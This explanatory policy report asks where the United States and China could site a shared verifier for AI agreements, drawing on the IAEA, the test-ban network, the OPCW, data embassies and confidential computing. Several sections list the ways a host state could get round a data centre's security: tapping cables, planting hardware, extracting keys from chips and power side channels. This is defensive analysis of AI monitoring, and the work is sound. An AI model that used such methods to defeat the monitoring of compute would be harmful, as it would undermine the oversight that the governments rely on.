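Rival states rely on three bodies to check treaties: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear test-ban organisation, both in Vienna, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each has its headquarters outside the main rival states, collects evidence on the territory of the states it checks, and has some of the analysis done in several countries. A host could disrupt the work by closing a headquarters, but much of the equipment and expertise would remain outside its control.

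### Why Washington and Moscow accepted Vienna

The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, began work in 1957. Vienna, Geneva, Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro were the candidates for its headquarters. Fischer explains in his history of the agency that Vienna lay on the frontier between the Western and Soviet spheres of influence and was acceptable to both sides. The occupying powers had left Austria only in 1955, when it declared itself permanently neutral. The founders also expected the agency to store large amounts of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb, another reason to choose a neutral site.

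The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission wanted the IAEA's headquarters in the United States, and its *Agenda Planning Session* (1956) shows officials discussing the location that March. By late May, Vienna was far ahead, with support from the Soviet bloc, India and many Western European countries, according to the U.S. State Department's *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*. Some American officials thought Geneva had better technical facilities, and the Soviet Union also seemed willing to accept Geneva. But the memo warned that opposing Vienna would probably fail and could let the Soviet Union portray Austria as abandoned by the West.

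The United States therefore accepted neutral ground partly because it was outnumbered. A shared verifier with only two main members would have no majority to push either of them towards a compromise.

Austria wanted the agency partly because it expected hosting to make the country safer. Fischer reports that Heinz Haymerle, an Austrian foreign ministry official, later explained that only Mexico had seemed to notice when Germany annexed Austria before the war. With an international organisation in Vienna, the world would notice if Austria disappeared again. Some opponents of CERN in Geneva had feared the opposite, that hosting it would make Switzerland a target. A host that believes an organisation makes it safer has a good reason not to drive the organisation out.

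The agency was based in a neutral city, but its first director general was an American congressman, Sterling Cole. Many delegations had expected a scientist from a neutral country, but the United States proposed Cole. The Soviet Union recorded its preference for a neutral candidate without forcing a vote. Apparently in return, a Czechoslovak ambassador became the first chairman of the agency's Board of Governors.

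### What Austria granted

The IAEA's headquarters agreement leaves Austria less power in most respects than the CERN and ITER agreements leave their hosts (IAEA, *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria*, 1959).

Austrian officials may not enter the agency's premises without the director general's consent, even to deliver court papers, and the agreement has no exception for emergencies. It also forbids Austria to intercept the agency's official communications, whereas CERN's agreement with Switzerland mentions censorship but not interception.

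Austria has little legal power to stop the IAEA's work in Vienna. The agency can make regulations for its own site, and these override any conflicting Austrian law except reasonable fire and sanitary rules. If Austria thinks a regulation goes too far, three arbitrators decide, and the regulation applies in the meantime. Delay therefore helps the agency, whereas at ITER it helps the host, because a French order to stop work can remain in force during arbitration. Austria must also use its powers to keep the site supplied with electricity, and it has promised the agency the same priority in a shortage that the United States promised the UN.

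Austria has promised entry to delegates, staff, experts, invited guests and accredited journalists. It must grant them visas on the same terms that the United States must grant visitors to the UN. Experts on IAEA missions are also immune from arrest as far as their work requires.

Austria's agreement with the agency ends only if both sides consent or the agency moves its permanent headquarters out of the country. Austria cannot end it by giving notice, as Switzerland can with its CERN agreement.

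The agreement has a security clause, but it is narrower than CERN's. Austria may take security precautions only "without prejudice to the independent and proper working of the IAEA". As at CERN, the host must contact the organisation quickly but could still act first in a crisis.

The agreement also lets the IAEA build research and technical facilities of any type. The agency needs Austria's approval for the safety arrangements only if a facility could endanger health, safety or property. Its laboratories are at Seibersdorf, south-east of Vienna. The IAEA lists a separate agreement with Austria on these laboratories, which its Board approved in 1982. Under a clause like the one on facilities, a shared verifier could probably build a data centre without the kind of licence that ITER needs from France.

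### How the IAEA divides the analysis

IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces in uranium enrichment plants with cotton cloths to collect dust. If a state says a plant enriches uranium only to the low level that power stations use, but the dust contains particles of highly enriched uranium, the plant may have made material for a weapon. The method can detect less than a trillionth of a gram, so it is hard to clean a plant well enough to hide earlier enrichment.

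The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* describes how all the cloths go to Seibersdorf, where staff screen them and replace their labels with codes. Some then go to partner laboratories. Particle analysis examines individual specks of uranium or plutonium, while bulk analysis measures the contents of the whole cloth. The two analyses are often done by different laboratories.

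The codes hide the country and place a sample came from. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* says staff also mix in control samples whose contents they already know. A laboratory that altered its results might be caught on one of these. The results go back to the agency's safeguards department, which keeps them in a central database and compares them with what the plant should have produced, according to *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards* by Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski.

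In August 2025 the network had 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission, according to the IAEA. The United States, Russia and China all had laboratories in it, more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Rivals can therefore keep sharing technical work even when their political relations are very bad.

This arrangement makes it harder for one laboratory to decide a result, but not every sample gets two identical tests. Particle and bulk analysis answer different questions, so each only partly checks the other. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* reports that Seibersdorf could analyse at most 20% of environmental samples, such as the cloths, but analysed nearly all samples of nuclear material itself. Analysis of the nuclear material samples, which help the agency check how much uranium or plutonium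 a state has, was therefore much more concentrated in Austria.

A full second test would reduce false alarms. Suppose a laboratory wrongly finds weapons-grade uranium in one of every 100 clean samples, and the agency tests 400 clean samples a year. Testing each sample once would produce about four false alarms a year. If the agency required two laboratories to agree, and their errors were independent, it would expect 400 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.04 false alarms a year, or one every 25 years. But the same rule would let a single dishonest laboratory suppress a true finding by disagreeing. When two laboratories disagree, a verifier should therefore send the sample to a third rather than dismiss the finding.

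Dividing the cloths at Seibersdorf creates another weakness. Someone who tampered with the cloths before that point could mislead every laboratory that received a share, so repeating the analysis at several laboratories would not help.

### From a test-ban station to every member

The rivals turned to Austria again in 1959, while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. N.Z. Press Association's *A-Test Ban Body* reports that on 20 July Soviet, American and British diplomats asked Austria to host a future control organisation, and that Austria agreed. Those talks did not produce a comprehensive ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature only in September 1996, again with Vienna as the seat. The Conference on Disarmament's *Informe del Colaborador de la Presidencia sobre la situacion* (1996) shows that negotiators were turning Austria's promises into a draft host agreement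 that summer, before states signed the treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. A preparatory commission nevertheless runs most of the planned monitoring network. The full plan has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations detect vibrations in the ground (seismic), sound in the oceans (hydroacoustic), very low sounds in the air (infrasound), and radioactive particles and gases (radionuclide).

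Suppose a seismic station in Russia records a tremor. Russian staff run the station, but its equipment digitally signs the data so that others can detect any later change. The station sends the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, usually by satellite or another secure link. Computers there combine the reading with those from other stations to estimate where and when the tremor happened, and analysts then correct the automatic results. Each member can receive the original data as well as the centre's bulletins, so American or Chinese experts who distrust the centre's analysis can do their own.

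A radionuclide reading takes longer. The station pumps air through a filter for about a day, lets the filter's natural radioactivity fade for another day, then measures the filter for a third. If the result suggests a nuclear explosion, the organisation can have two laboratories examine parts of the same filter.

Austria has little to gain by entering the Vienna centre. It could not keep a reading secret when other members already had it, and as a member it already has access to most of what it might steal. It also could not force the centre to declare a suspicious event innocent, because the treaty leaves that judgement to the members. Austria could still interrupt the service by cutting off the building. Large states could then exchange data directly, but smaller states without their own analysts would lose much of their ability to check compliance.

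### The silent stations of August 2019

A state that hosts a monitoring station can do more to withhold data than the state that hosts the headquarters. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Three seismic stations and one infrasound station in the test-ban network recorded the blast.

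Two days later, the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting. Those at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. Russia has eight such stations under the treaty, so at least half of them stopped transmitting within a week of the explosion.

Lassina Zerbo, who led the test-ban organisation, said the stations' operators had reported communication and network problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, argued that the accident was not the organisation's business and that sending radionuclide data was voluntary. His second argument had some legal basis, since the treaty was not in force. On 20 August, after parts of the network had sent no data for at least a week, Zerbo announced that two stations were working again and sending their backlog of data. He thanked Russia for its cooperation.

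The United States disputed that the accident was harmless. In October, a State Department official said a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia's own weather service had reported short-lived radioactive isotopes in Severodvinsk, which are hard to explain without some kind of reactor.

The timing makes a deliberate shutdown plausible, because the stations' data could have shown what kind of nuclear material was involved. But a fault in a shared network could also have stopped several stations from transmitting, and Bilibino is thousands of kilometres from Nyonoksa. The public evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

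Whatever the cause, other members could see which stations had stopped and when, and could look for traces at stations in other countries. A state that withholds a reading from this network therefore draws attention to itself, though it may still keep others from learning exactly what happened.

A station that loses its connection can keep sampling air and send the results later, but if someone turns off the pump, that day's air can never be sampled. A verifier's sensors in a data centre should likewise keep recording during a network failure and store the record under a seal that the operator cannot break unnoticed. The treaty should also require a physical inspection after a gap in the data of more than, say, two days, so that a state could not repeatedly blame the network.

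### The Hague and the operation of 2018

The OPCW checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. In 1992, negotiators chose The Hague for its headquarters over Vienna and Geneva, after a strong campaign by the Dutch government. The Netherlands belonged to NATO, so Russia accepted a host from the alliance it had recently opposed. A verifier's host may therefore not have to be neutral, but negotiators made this choice just after the Cold War, when Russia's relations with the West were unusually good.

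Those relations had become much worse by 2018. That spring the OPCW was working on the nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, and on a reported chemical attack at Douma in Syria. Britain blamed Russia for the poisoning, and Western governments blamed the Syrian government, a Russian ally, for the reported attack.

On 10 April, four officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They rented a car and parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. In the boot they had an antenna and other equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped the operation on 13 April, seized the equipment and put the men on a flight to Moscow. The Dutch government made the case public that October. Russia denied that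 the men had been on a hacking mission.

The OPCW's inviolability did not keep the Russians out of its network, because they did not need to enter the building. The Dutch could still act because the car was outside the premises. The organisation depended on its host to notice a threat and confront the government behind it, even though that government was an OPCW member.

However, an intelligence service that can find spies around a building is also well placed to spy on it. Members that trust the Netherlands may welcome Dutch surveillance outside the OPCW, while Russia may see it as another danger. A verifier would face the same problem in any country with capable security services, but in a country with weak ones it would be more exposed to everyone else's spies.

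The IAEA's strong headquarters agreement with Austria does not bind other governments, and it has not stopped them from eavesdropping on the agency either. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that the United States had intercepted calls between the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, and Iranian diplomats. Austrian criminal law has also traditionally punished secret intelligence work only if it harmed Austria, which gave the police little reason to pursue people who spied on organisations in Vienna. In 2024, Austria's justice minister proposed extending the offence to cover such spying.

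Laboratories can be targets too. The Dutch found that the four Russians planned to travel on to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. At least two approved laboratories must analyse each sample the OPCW sends away for testing, which makes a false result less likely but gives spies more laboratories to target.

The day after the expulsion, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that Spiez had found traces of another chemical agent, BZ, in the Salisbury samples. The OPCW replied that its staff had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to test the laboratories. Control samples can expose a bad laboratory, but a government can also use them to make a misleading claim. The OPCW could answer this one because it knew what it had added and could compare the laboratories' reports.

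### What fails when the evidence is secret

The three bodies divide their work in similar ways, but they share evidence very differently.

| Body | Where evidence comes from | Who analyses it | Who can see the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors, cameras and samples at nuclear sites | Seibersdorf and laboratories in member states | Mainly IAEA staff, while outside laboratories see coded samples |
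| Test-ban organisation | Stations that host countries run | The Vienna data centre and any member's own experts | Every member |
| OPCW | Inspectors and samples at chemical sites or places of alleged attacks | OPCW staff and at least two laboratories for samples sent away | Mainly OPCW staff and the inspected state |

Like existing treaty verifiers, a shared verifier for AI could have its headquarters in a third state and place sensors in each rival's data centres. This would limit what the host could stop. If the host closed the headquarters, the sensors could keep recording until the members opened a new one.

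Host-state agreements would not force a rival to allow inspections. The IAEA's most serious public dispute over access in 2025 and 2026 was with Iran, a state it inspects, rather than with Austria, its host. In a statement to its Board in March 2026, the IAEA (2026) said Iran had continued to let inspectors into facilities that the attacks of June 2025 had not affected, but had withheld other reports and access that its safeguards agreement required. Austria could not resolve this dispute by treating the agency well. American sanctions on the International Criminal Court have also shown that the Netherlands cannot fully protect the organizations it hosts from outsiders.

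The test-ban organisation's best defence against its host is to give everyone the same data. This would fail for a verifier that handled a company's model weights or training code, because a copy of the weights gives its holder the model itself, whereas a seismic reading does not help another country build a bomb. Sending every member a copy would do the damage that the verifier's security was supposed to prevent. If the verifier kept one copy at its headquarters, the host could again hope to steal the evidence or stop others from seeing it.

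AI verification also has no close equivalent to the IAEA's coded samples. A laboratory can measure dust without knowing where it came from, but engineers who examine a large model's code and data may quickly recognise which company made it. Even if they did not, they would have seen the company's secrets. Sending the material to a second laboratory in a rival state would therefore be unacceptable, and using a laboratory in a neutral state would add another government that might gain access.

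American and Chinese experts could instead check the same computation together inside one secure facility. This would give the verifier two independent judgements, like the second opinion that protects the IAEA's findings, without a second copy of the secret. But with only one location, the host could interrupt both teams by cutting the power, and faulty hardware could mislead both at once.

The verifier could still send every member the times of inspections, the condition of seals, and a short digital fingerprint of each secret file. The fingerprint would reveal almost nothing about the file's contents but would change if anyone altered them. Members would then notice a missing report, as they did when Dubna and Kirov stopped reporting, and could later check whether a stored file was the original. To repeat the analysis, they would still need access to the secret file and the building that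 held it.

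## Can a data centre be made inviolable?

A treaty can forbid a host state from entering a data centre, but the owners may never find out if the host breaks the treaty, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Governments still rely on this kind of legal protection for data embassies, which are servers that hold one state's data in another state under an agreement or law that limits the host's access.

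### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia and Luxembourg signed a data embassy agreement on 20 June 2017. According to Euronews (2019), the servers in Luxembourg hold the data Estonia would need to keep its government and main public services running if it lost its servers at home. The Luxembourg bill to approve the agreement, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), contains the agreement's full text and a government commentary.

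Article 3 makes the server room inviolable. Luxembourg may not search or seize it, and no official, soldier or police officer may enter without approval from Estonia's authorised representative. Luxembourg can presume approval in a fire or another dangerous emergency that needs immediate protective measures. The agreement does not require anyone from Estonia to be present during such an entry, so a false alarm could give an intruder a few minutes alone with the servers. A verifier would want its own guards to accompany fire crews and its engineers to check the machines afterwards.

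Articles 5 and 6 protect the contents of the room. The equipment and software licences are immune from every form of legal process, and all stored data counts as Estonian state archives, which are inviolable. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor them, restrict them or compromise their confidentiality, which seems to rule out interception.

As host, Luxembourg must also provide the room in full working condition, in return for rent, and protect it to the same standard as its own state. The commentary says that the building's physical security will meet NATO standards. If an event beyond either side's control interrupts communications, the data centre gets the same priority as an embassy. The agreement has no clause on electricity, unlike Austria's with the IAEA, though a separate lease may cover it.

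Unlike CERN's hosts, Luxembourg did not reserve a general right to take security measures, which makes the agreement unusually strong on paper. But it gives people no immunities, so it does not protect an Estonian engineer who knows the passwords against arrest or questioning in Luxembourg.

Either state can end the agreement on 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand over the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, it must protect the data and equipment as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia can collect them. This rule would matter if an invader installed its own government in Tallinn and demanded the servers. A verifier's treaty would need a similar rule for disputes between its members. For example, it could allow the host to release the archive only to both rivals together.

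Estonia has strong treaty rights over its data centre in Luxembourg, but the site remains Luxembourg territory. Luxembourg's commentary on the agreement states that the data centre is not an embassy in law and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. This contradicts Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, who told Euronews that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Under Article 8, international and EU law govern the agreement, and Luxembourg's own law fills any gaps.

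Monaco made a similar arrangement for a different reason. It covers only about two square kilometres, so a single flood or earthquake could hit both its main data centre and any backup at home. It signed an agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021, which Luxembourg's parliament approved on 9 November 2022, according to DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022). The agreement bars Luxembourg's officials from the premises and protects the data. The Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* reports that a copy of Monaco's government cloud now runs in Bissen.

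The Estonian and Monegasque data embassies in Luxembourg do not test the law very hard. Luxembourg has little reason to read their records, and both owners keep the originals at home. Each embassy also has a single owner, who decides whom to admit. A verifier in a rival's territory would hold secrets that its host badly wanted, and its owners would not trust each other with the keys.

### Bahrain's law and Saudi Arabia's draft

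Bahrain protects foreign data by statute. Its Legislative Decree 56 of 2018 gives foreign courts exclusive jurisdiction over content that foreign customers store in Bahraini data centres, subject to an exception in the same section, according to the text published by Bahrain's Legislation and Legal Opinion Commission. Al Tamimi & Company's *Diplomatic immunity for data* explains that the law and authorities of the customer's home state govern the data. This applies only to states that Bahrain has designated. The *Data Interoperability* page on the government portal, Bahrain.bh, still listed the decree in February 2026.

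Bahrain can amend its statute without asking any other government. Its choice-of-law rule would also work badly for a verifier. If a Chinese company's training records came under the exclusive jurisdiction of Chinese courts, a Chinese judge could order the verifier to delete evidence against the company. American courts would have the same power over American companies' records. A verifier's archive needs protection from the courts of every member, including the state the records came from.

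Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. It proposed three kinds of data centre for foreign users. In one, the "virtual hub", an approved company would run the centre while the law of the customer's home state governed the data, as Al Tamimi & Company (2025) summarise it. In May 2026, CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still described the law as a draft.

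The draft would leave Saudi Arabia with much more power than Luxembourg has. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the Council of Ministers could terminate any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ended. A virtual hub's protections would last only 120 days after that. The kingdom could also act if it reasonably considered that hosting the data might harm another state or interfere in that state's internal affairs. A government that a verifier had caught cheating would probably call the finding interference, and could ask the Saudis to use this power.

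### INTERPOL's files

A host may also have honest reasons to worry about what an organisation stores on its territory. France faced this problem with INTERPOL, the international police organisation, which had been based there since 1946. A French law of January 1978 gave people a right of access to information about themselves and created a national regulator for computer files. INTERPOL's 1972 headquarters agreement had no rule on the subject. The Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord entre le Gouvernement* (1983) explains that France could therefore have considered applying the law to INTERPOL, but expected serious difficulties in doing so.

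According to the Red Notice Law Journal, a lawyer's blog, France argued that its law should govern files on French soil, and INTERPOL disagreed. Some people suggested that INTERPOL should leave France. Police forces in other countries had sent it information in confidence, and they might have sent less if a French regulator could read it.

INTERPOL and France signed a new agreement on 3 November 1982. Article 7 makes INTERPOL's archives inviolable wherever they are. Article 8 puts the files under INTERPOL's internal control, but under rules it agreed with France in an exchange of letters. The letters required INTERPOL to set up a commission of five members of different nationalities. INTERPOL chose one independent member, France chose another, and those two chose a senior judicial figure as president. The other two were a member of INTERPOL's executive committee and a computing expert, whom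 the president picked from INTERPOL's list of five candidates.

The commission checked that personal information was accurate, that INTERPOL held it for a definite purpose and a limited time, and that it complied with INTERPOL's constitution, which bars the organisation from political, military, religious and racial matters. Anyone from a member state could ask the commission to check any file on them. The commission would confirm that it had checked, without revealing whether a file existed. This gave France some assurance about the files without giving its officials a right to inspect them.

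Politicians in France and Europe doubted that an internal body could be effective. *The Legal Status of the Supervisory Board for the Control of Interpol* (2013) defends the commission's independence, noting that none of its members answered to INTERPOL's secretary general. It also argues that INTERPOL could abolish the commission without France's consent, because INTERPOL's General Assembly had created it by its own resolution. France later seems to have accepted this position. The 2008 headquarters agreement no longer mentions the commission, which is now part of INTERPOL's own structure. The text of the agreement that INTERPOL publishes still makes the archives inviolable.

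The compromise had two weak points. Under the letters, the commission could not alter a file itself; it reported its findings to the executive committee so that INTERPOL could make the necessary changes. France also kept the right, in Article 23, to take any measures it considered useful for its security and public order, so the archives were safe only as long as France did not use that clause.

A similar commission could ease some of a host's fears about a verifier. Suppose Switzerland hosted one and worried that it was collecting personal data about Swiss citizens, or that one rival was using it to spy on Swiss companies. A panel with one Swiss, one American and one Chinese member could search the records on site, confirm that they contained only what the treaty allowed, and report nothing else. The Swiss government would then have less reason or excuse to send in the police.

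The Swiss member would still see secrets that other governments would pay for, so both rivals would want to approve the appointment. The panel would also be too slow if the host feared an immediate danger, such as a stolen AI model running on the verifier's computers. And the panel would not restrain a host that wanted to read the records for its own benefit.

### Getting in without opening the door

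A host that wants a verifier's secrets has several ways around inviolability. Its agents could enter disguised as maintenance workers, or tap the data cables where they run under a public street. They could intercept a crate of servers at the airport and add a component, or try to bribe an employee at home. The host could also cut the power at a substation kilometres away.

Only the night entry requires anyone to set foot on the premises, which is the act that inviolability most clearly forbids. Russian officers tried to get into the OPCW's network without entering its building, from a car parked next door. A treaty can prohibit the other methods too, but the verifier's members would have to notice a violation before they could act on it.

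Engineers can make a data centre's secrets harder to read and break-ins easier to detect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) describes how rival states could do this in a mutually verified data centre, whose hardware and software every party has been able to inspect and accept. The report also considers where such a centre could be located.

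### Encryption and shared keys

Suppose a Chinese company has to show that it trained a model within agreed limits. While the training runs, equipment in its own data centre produces digital fingerprints of the training records, and both governments keep copies of the fingerprints. The company later encrypts the records and sends them to the verifier, so anyone who taps the cable gets only scrambled data.

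The verifier's computers have to decrypt the records to check them, which gives a host its best chance to read them. Confidential computing reduces this risk. The chip decrypts the data only inside a protected area that even the computer's operator cannot read. It also uses a secret key built into the hardware to sign a statement of which program it is running, so American and Chinese engineers can confirm that it is the one they both approved. The program compares the records with the earlier fingerprints, runs the test, releases the result and deletes the records.

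Harack and colleagues also suggest a gateway that encrypts everything leaving the building with keys from both sides. Neither rival could then read a copied file without the other's key. A neutral party could hold a third key, and the members would have to choose how many keys open a file. Requiring all three gives the strongest secrecy but lets any one holder lock everyone out. Requiring any two prevents this, but the neutral party and one rival could together read the other rival's secrets.

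Encryption of this kind would let the verifier keep backups in another country at much less risk, because that country's government could not read them without the keys. If the host destroyed the originals, the evidence would survive, though the members would still need trusted computers somewhere to examine it.

The weakest point is the secret key inside each chip. Harack and colleagues note serious open questions about whether such keys are secure, and a host with physical access could try to extract one. Chips also leak information through their electricity use. Someone who measures a single chip's power a thousand times a second may be able to recover data from it despite confidential computing. Readings for a whole building do not carry the same risk. The host's power company would learn little more than roughly how much computing the verifier was doing, provided nobody had hidden a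 meter inside.

### Seals, sensors and joint inspection

A tamper-evident enclosure is a case or room that shows when someone has opened it. It can surround one chip, a rack of servers or a whole building. One simple seal is glitter set in glue, which dries in a random pattern that is very hard to reproduce. Inspectors can photograph the pattern and check later that it has not changed. Cameras, microphones and motion sensors can monitor the enclosure without recording what the chips calculate. The computers inside can also answer a coded signal from each rival every few seconds, so the rivals would notice at once if someone removed a machine to alter it.

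These measures would not keep out a determined government, but they would show the other members that the host had broken the treaty. Those members could then protest, move their secrets or suspend checks on their own territory.

Seals are useful only if the equipment was clean when the members sealed it. Inspectors from both sides would therefore examine the building and its wiring before it opened. They would return whenever repairs were made, at random times, and whenever either side was suspicious. Engineers from both sides would review the software together, or the two sides would publish it and pay outsiders who found flaws.

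Advanced chips are the hardest part to inspect. They have tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. Testing a sample helps only against widespread tampering. Suppose the verifier takes apart 50 of its 5,000 chips, and its engineers would recognise an altered one. If someone had altered 500 chips, the sample would have about a 99.5% chance of including at least one. If someone had altered a single chip, the chance would be 1%, and one chip might be enough to leak a secret.

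The proposed solution is to trust the advanced chips as little as possible. The members would put them inside an enclosure and control its connections with simpler, older chips that both sides can inspect. If the members could not agree on one trustworthy device to record the traffic, the two rivals and a third party could each supply one, and any mismatch between the three records would raise an alarm. These controls would make it difficult for a hidden function in an advanced chip to send data out. It might still hide a few bits in the last digits of a legitimate result, so the members would also want the verifier to release only very short answers, ideally just "compliant" or "not compliant".

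### What exists in 2026

| Host's method | Protection | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the cables | Encryption in transit | In everyday use |
| Copy data from the computers | Confidential computing | On sale in recent Nvidia chips, but doubtful against a state that controls the building |
| Enter secretly | Seals, cameras and sensors | Long used in arms control, but not yet proven for a large AI data centre |
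| Alter the hardware | Joint inspection and simple boundary devices | Inspection methods exist, while the devices are designs and prototypes |
| Recruit an employee | Keys that no one person or side can use alone | Technically possible now, though staff can still reveal what they have seen |

The individual components are much more mature than the complete system. In 2025 Harack and colleagues knew of no system that could keep a company's computing secret and also let the company prove exactly what it had done. They thought existing hardware could approximate one, and judged that a few years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable. They also warned that no civilian AI data centre was thought able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state. A verifier's host would be a capable state that also had control of the building.

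Two pilots were under way in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's test system, a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with devices that copy the network traffic so that another computer can repeat part of the work and compare the results. Amodo is also developing ways to prove that a computer has wiped its memory. A verifier would need such proof before a company would send it secrets. In the second pilot, the startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team attacks the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

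Lucid's approach is more informative for a shared verifier, because a defence that only its makers have tested would not persuade a rival. But both pilots mainly test whether a data centre's operator is telling the truth. A hostile host would also control the streets, the power lines and the airport, and could keep attacking for years. American and Chinese engineers would have to test a full-size facility against that kind of attacker before either government could reasonably trust it with a company's most valuable model.

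### What a host could still stop

Technology can greatly limit a host state's ability to read the data in a data centre, but it can do little to prevent the host from stopping the computers. They need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which arrive through the host's territory.

Generators would help only for a short time. A centre with 5,000 H100 chips would use about 7 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. To supply that, diesel generators would burn roughly 45,000 litres a day, more than a typical tanker lorry carries. A week's fuel would protect the verifier from an ordinary blackout, but a host that had cut the power on purpose could also stop the lorries.

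Some defences that stop the host from reading the verifier's data make it easier for the host to halt the verifier's work. If the computers erase their keys whenever a sensor detects an intruder, the host can wipe the working data simply by setting off a sensor. The members could limit the damage by keeping encrypted backups abroad, but they would have to bring new keys and inspect every machine before work resumed. The host could refuse to admit their engineers.

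The members could also design the chips to stop working if anyone seized them. This would make seizure less tempting, because the host could not use the chips for its own AI projects. The members would still lose as much, however, so a host could still threaten to close the centre to demand concessions.

Remote checks would reduce the effect of the host's power to keep people out. If the host refused an American inspector a visa, she could still check from Washington whether the computers were responding to signals and running the approved program. But she could not examine a broken seal or replace a failed chip, so both sides would trust less of the centre with each repair she missed.

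A host could not easily hide a shutdown, since both rivals would see the signals stop within seconds. But a government that wanted three weeks to finish a forbidden training run might not need to hide it. Only a second centre outside that government's control could keep checking during those weeks.

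## Where could rival states put a shared verifier for AI agreements?

No site would fully satisfy both the United States and China. The least bad arrangement is probably monitoring equipment inside each country's data centres, plus a few small centres in third countries for checks that neither would let the other host. The two governments are not known to be negotiating anything like this, so the options come from researchers' proposals and the record of existing international bodies.

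### What the site needs

A shared verifier needs hardware that both rivals have inspected and accepted, electricity, chips, entry for both sides' staff, secrecy, and a way to keep working if a host turns against it.

Electricity is the easiest of these. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 10^27 operations, and the verifier repeats a randomly chosen thousandth of the work. A centre with 5,000 H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, would finish in about five days. It would draw about 7 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of Switzerland's average consumption, so almost any developed country could supply it.

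A site where the rivals trained their largest models together, however, could need a lot of power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that a training run that could be possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of power, about three-quarters of the power Switzerland uses.

How much secrecy each side needs depends on what the agreement limits, and Harack and colleagues point out that one side may worry more than the other. If the agreement only caps operations, the main secret is the company's model, and the company's government will want the check done at home. But the inspecting side may have secrets too. A good test of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen itself contains dangerous knowledge, so its owner would not want to run it in a building its rival controls.

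Governments may bar some models from leaving the country. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5, but only approved American users could use the more capable Mythos 5. A verifier in Geneva with Chinese engineers on its staff could not have examined Mythos 5 without an American exemption.

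### The case for a neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues assume that a host can always seize a facility by force, even if other countries' guards protect it as they would an embassy. Without using force, the host can limit which people and equipment reach the site and monitor the signals that leave it. The host also gains some reassurance that nobody is stealing its data or tampering with its computations. If the site were in the United States, the American government would have more of that reassurance and China would have less.

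Their proposal combines two kinds of neutrality. The rivals would share control of the building through layers of security checks, and nothing would normally enter or leave unless both agreed. The host would be a state that is not strongly aligned with either. They think this may be one of the best options, and they expect location to be a key part of any negotiation. They don't name a country when they discuss location.

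Each rival might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every storage device in the centre without asking the other. This would protect its secrets during a raid, but also let either rival stop the verifier. A government about to be caught breaking the agreement could claim to have detected a break-in and erase the evidence. The members would need backups abroad and a rule that a wipe triggers an immediate inspection of the side that ordered it.

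Harack and colleagues see no reason to think that a neutral centre would give its host much diplomatic or military power. They add that having several centres in different countries would prevent any one host from threatening a shutdown to extract concessions. The second point weakens the first, since a host that could extract concessions would have some power. That power would be greatest when one rival most needed the centre's findings about the other.

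They also describe a much larger neutral centre, where the rivals would train or run their models as well as check them. The models would never have to leave the building for a check, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. A state that broke the agreement would lose the chips it had placed there. The rivals could move chips to neutral territory gradually and in step, so that their commitments grew together. However, having so many chips in one place would also make hold-up much more tempting for the host.

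Another approach is to control the chips through licences. Each chip would run only while it kept receiving valid digital licences, so the location that matters is where the licences are issued. If a state issues its own licences under the other side's observation, it can leave the agreement with all its chips working. If the other side issues them, a state that leaves can lose the use of its chips, but its rival also has the power to switch off its computers. Several key holders can also share the power to issue licences. If all of them have to approve, any one can block a licence, and destroying one key stops all future licences.

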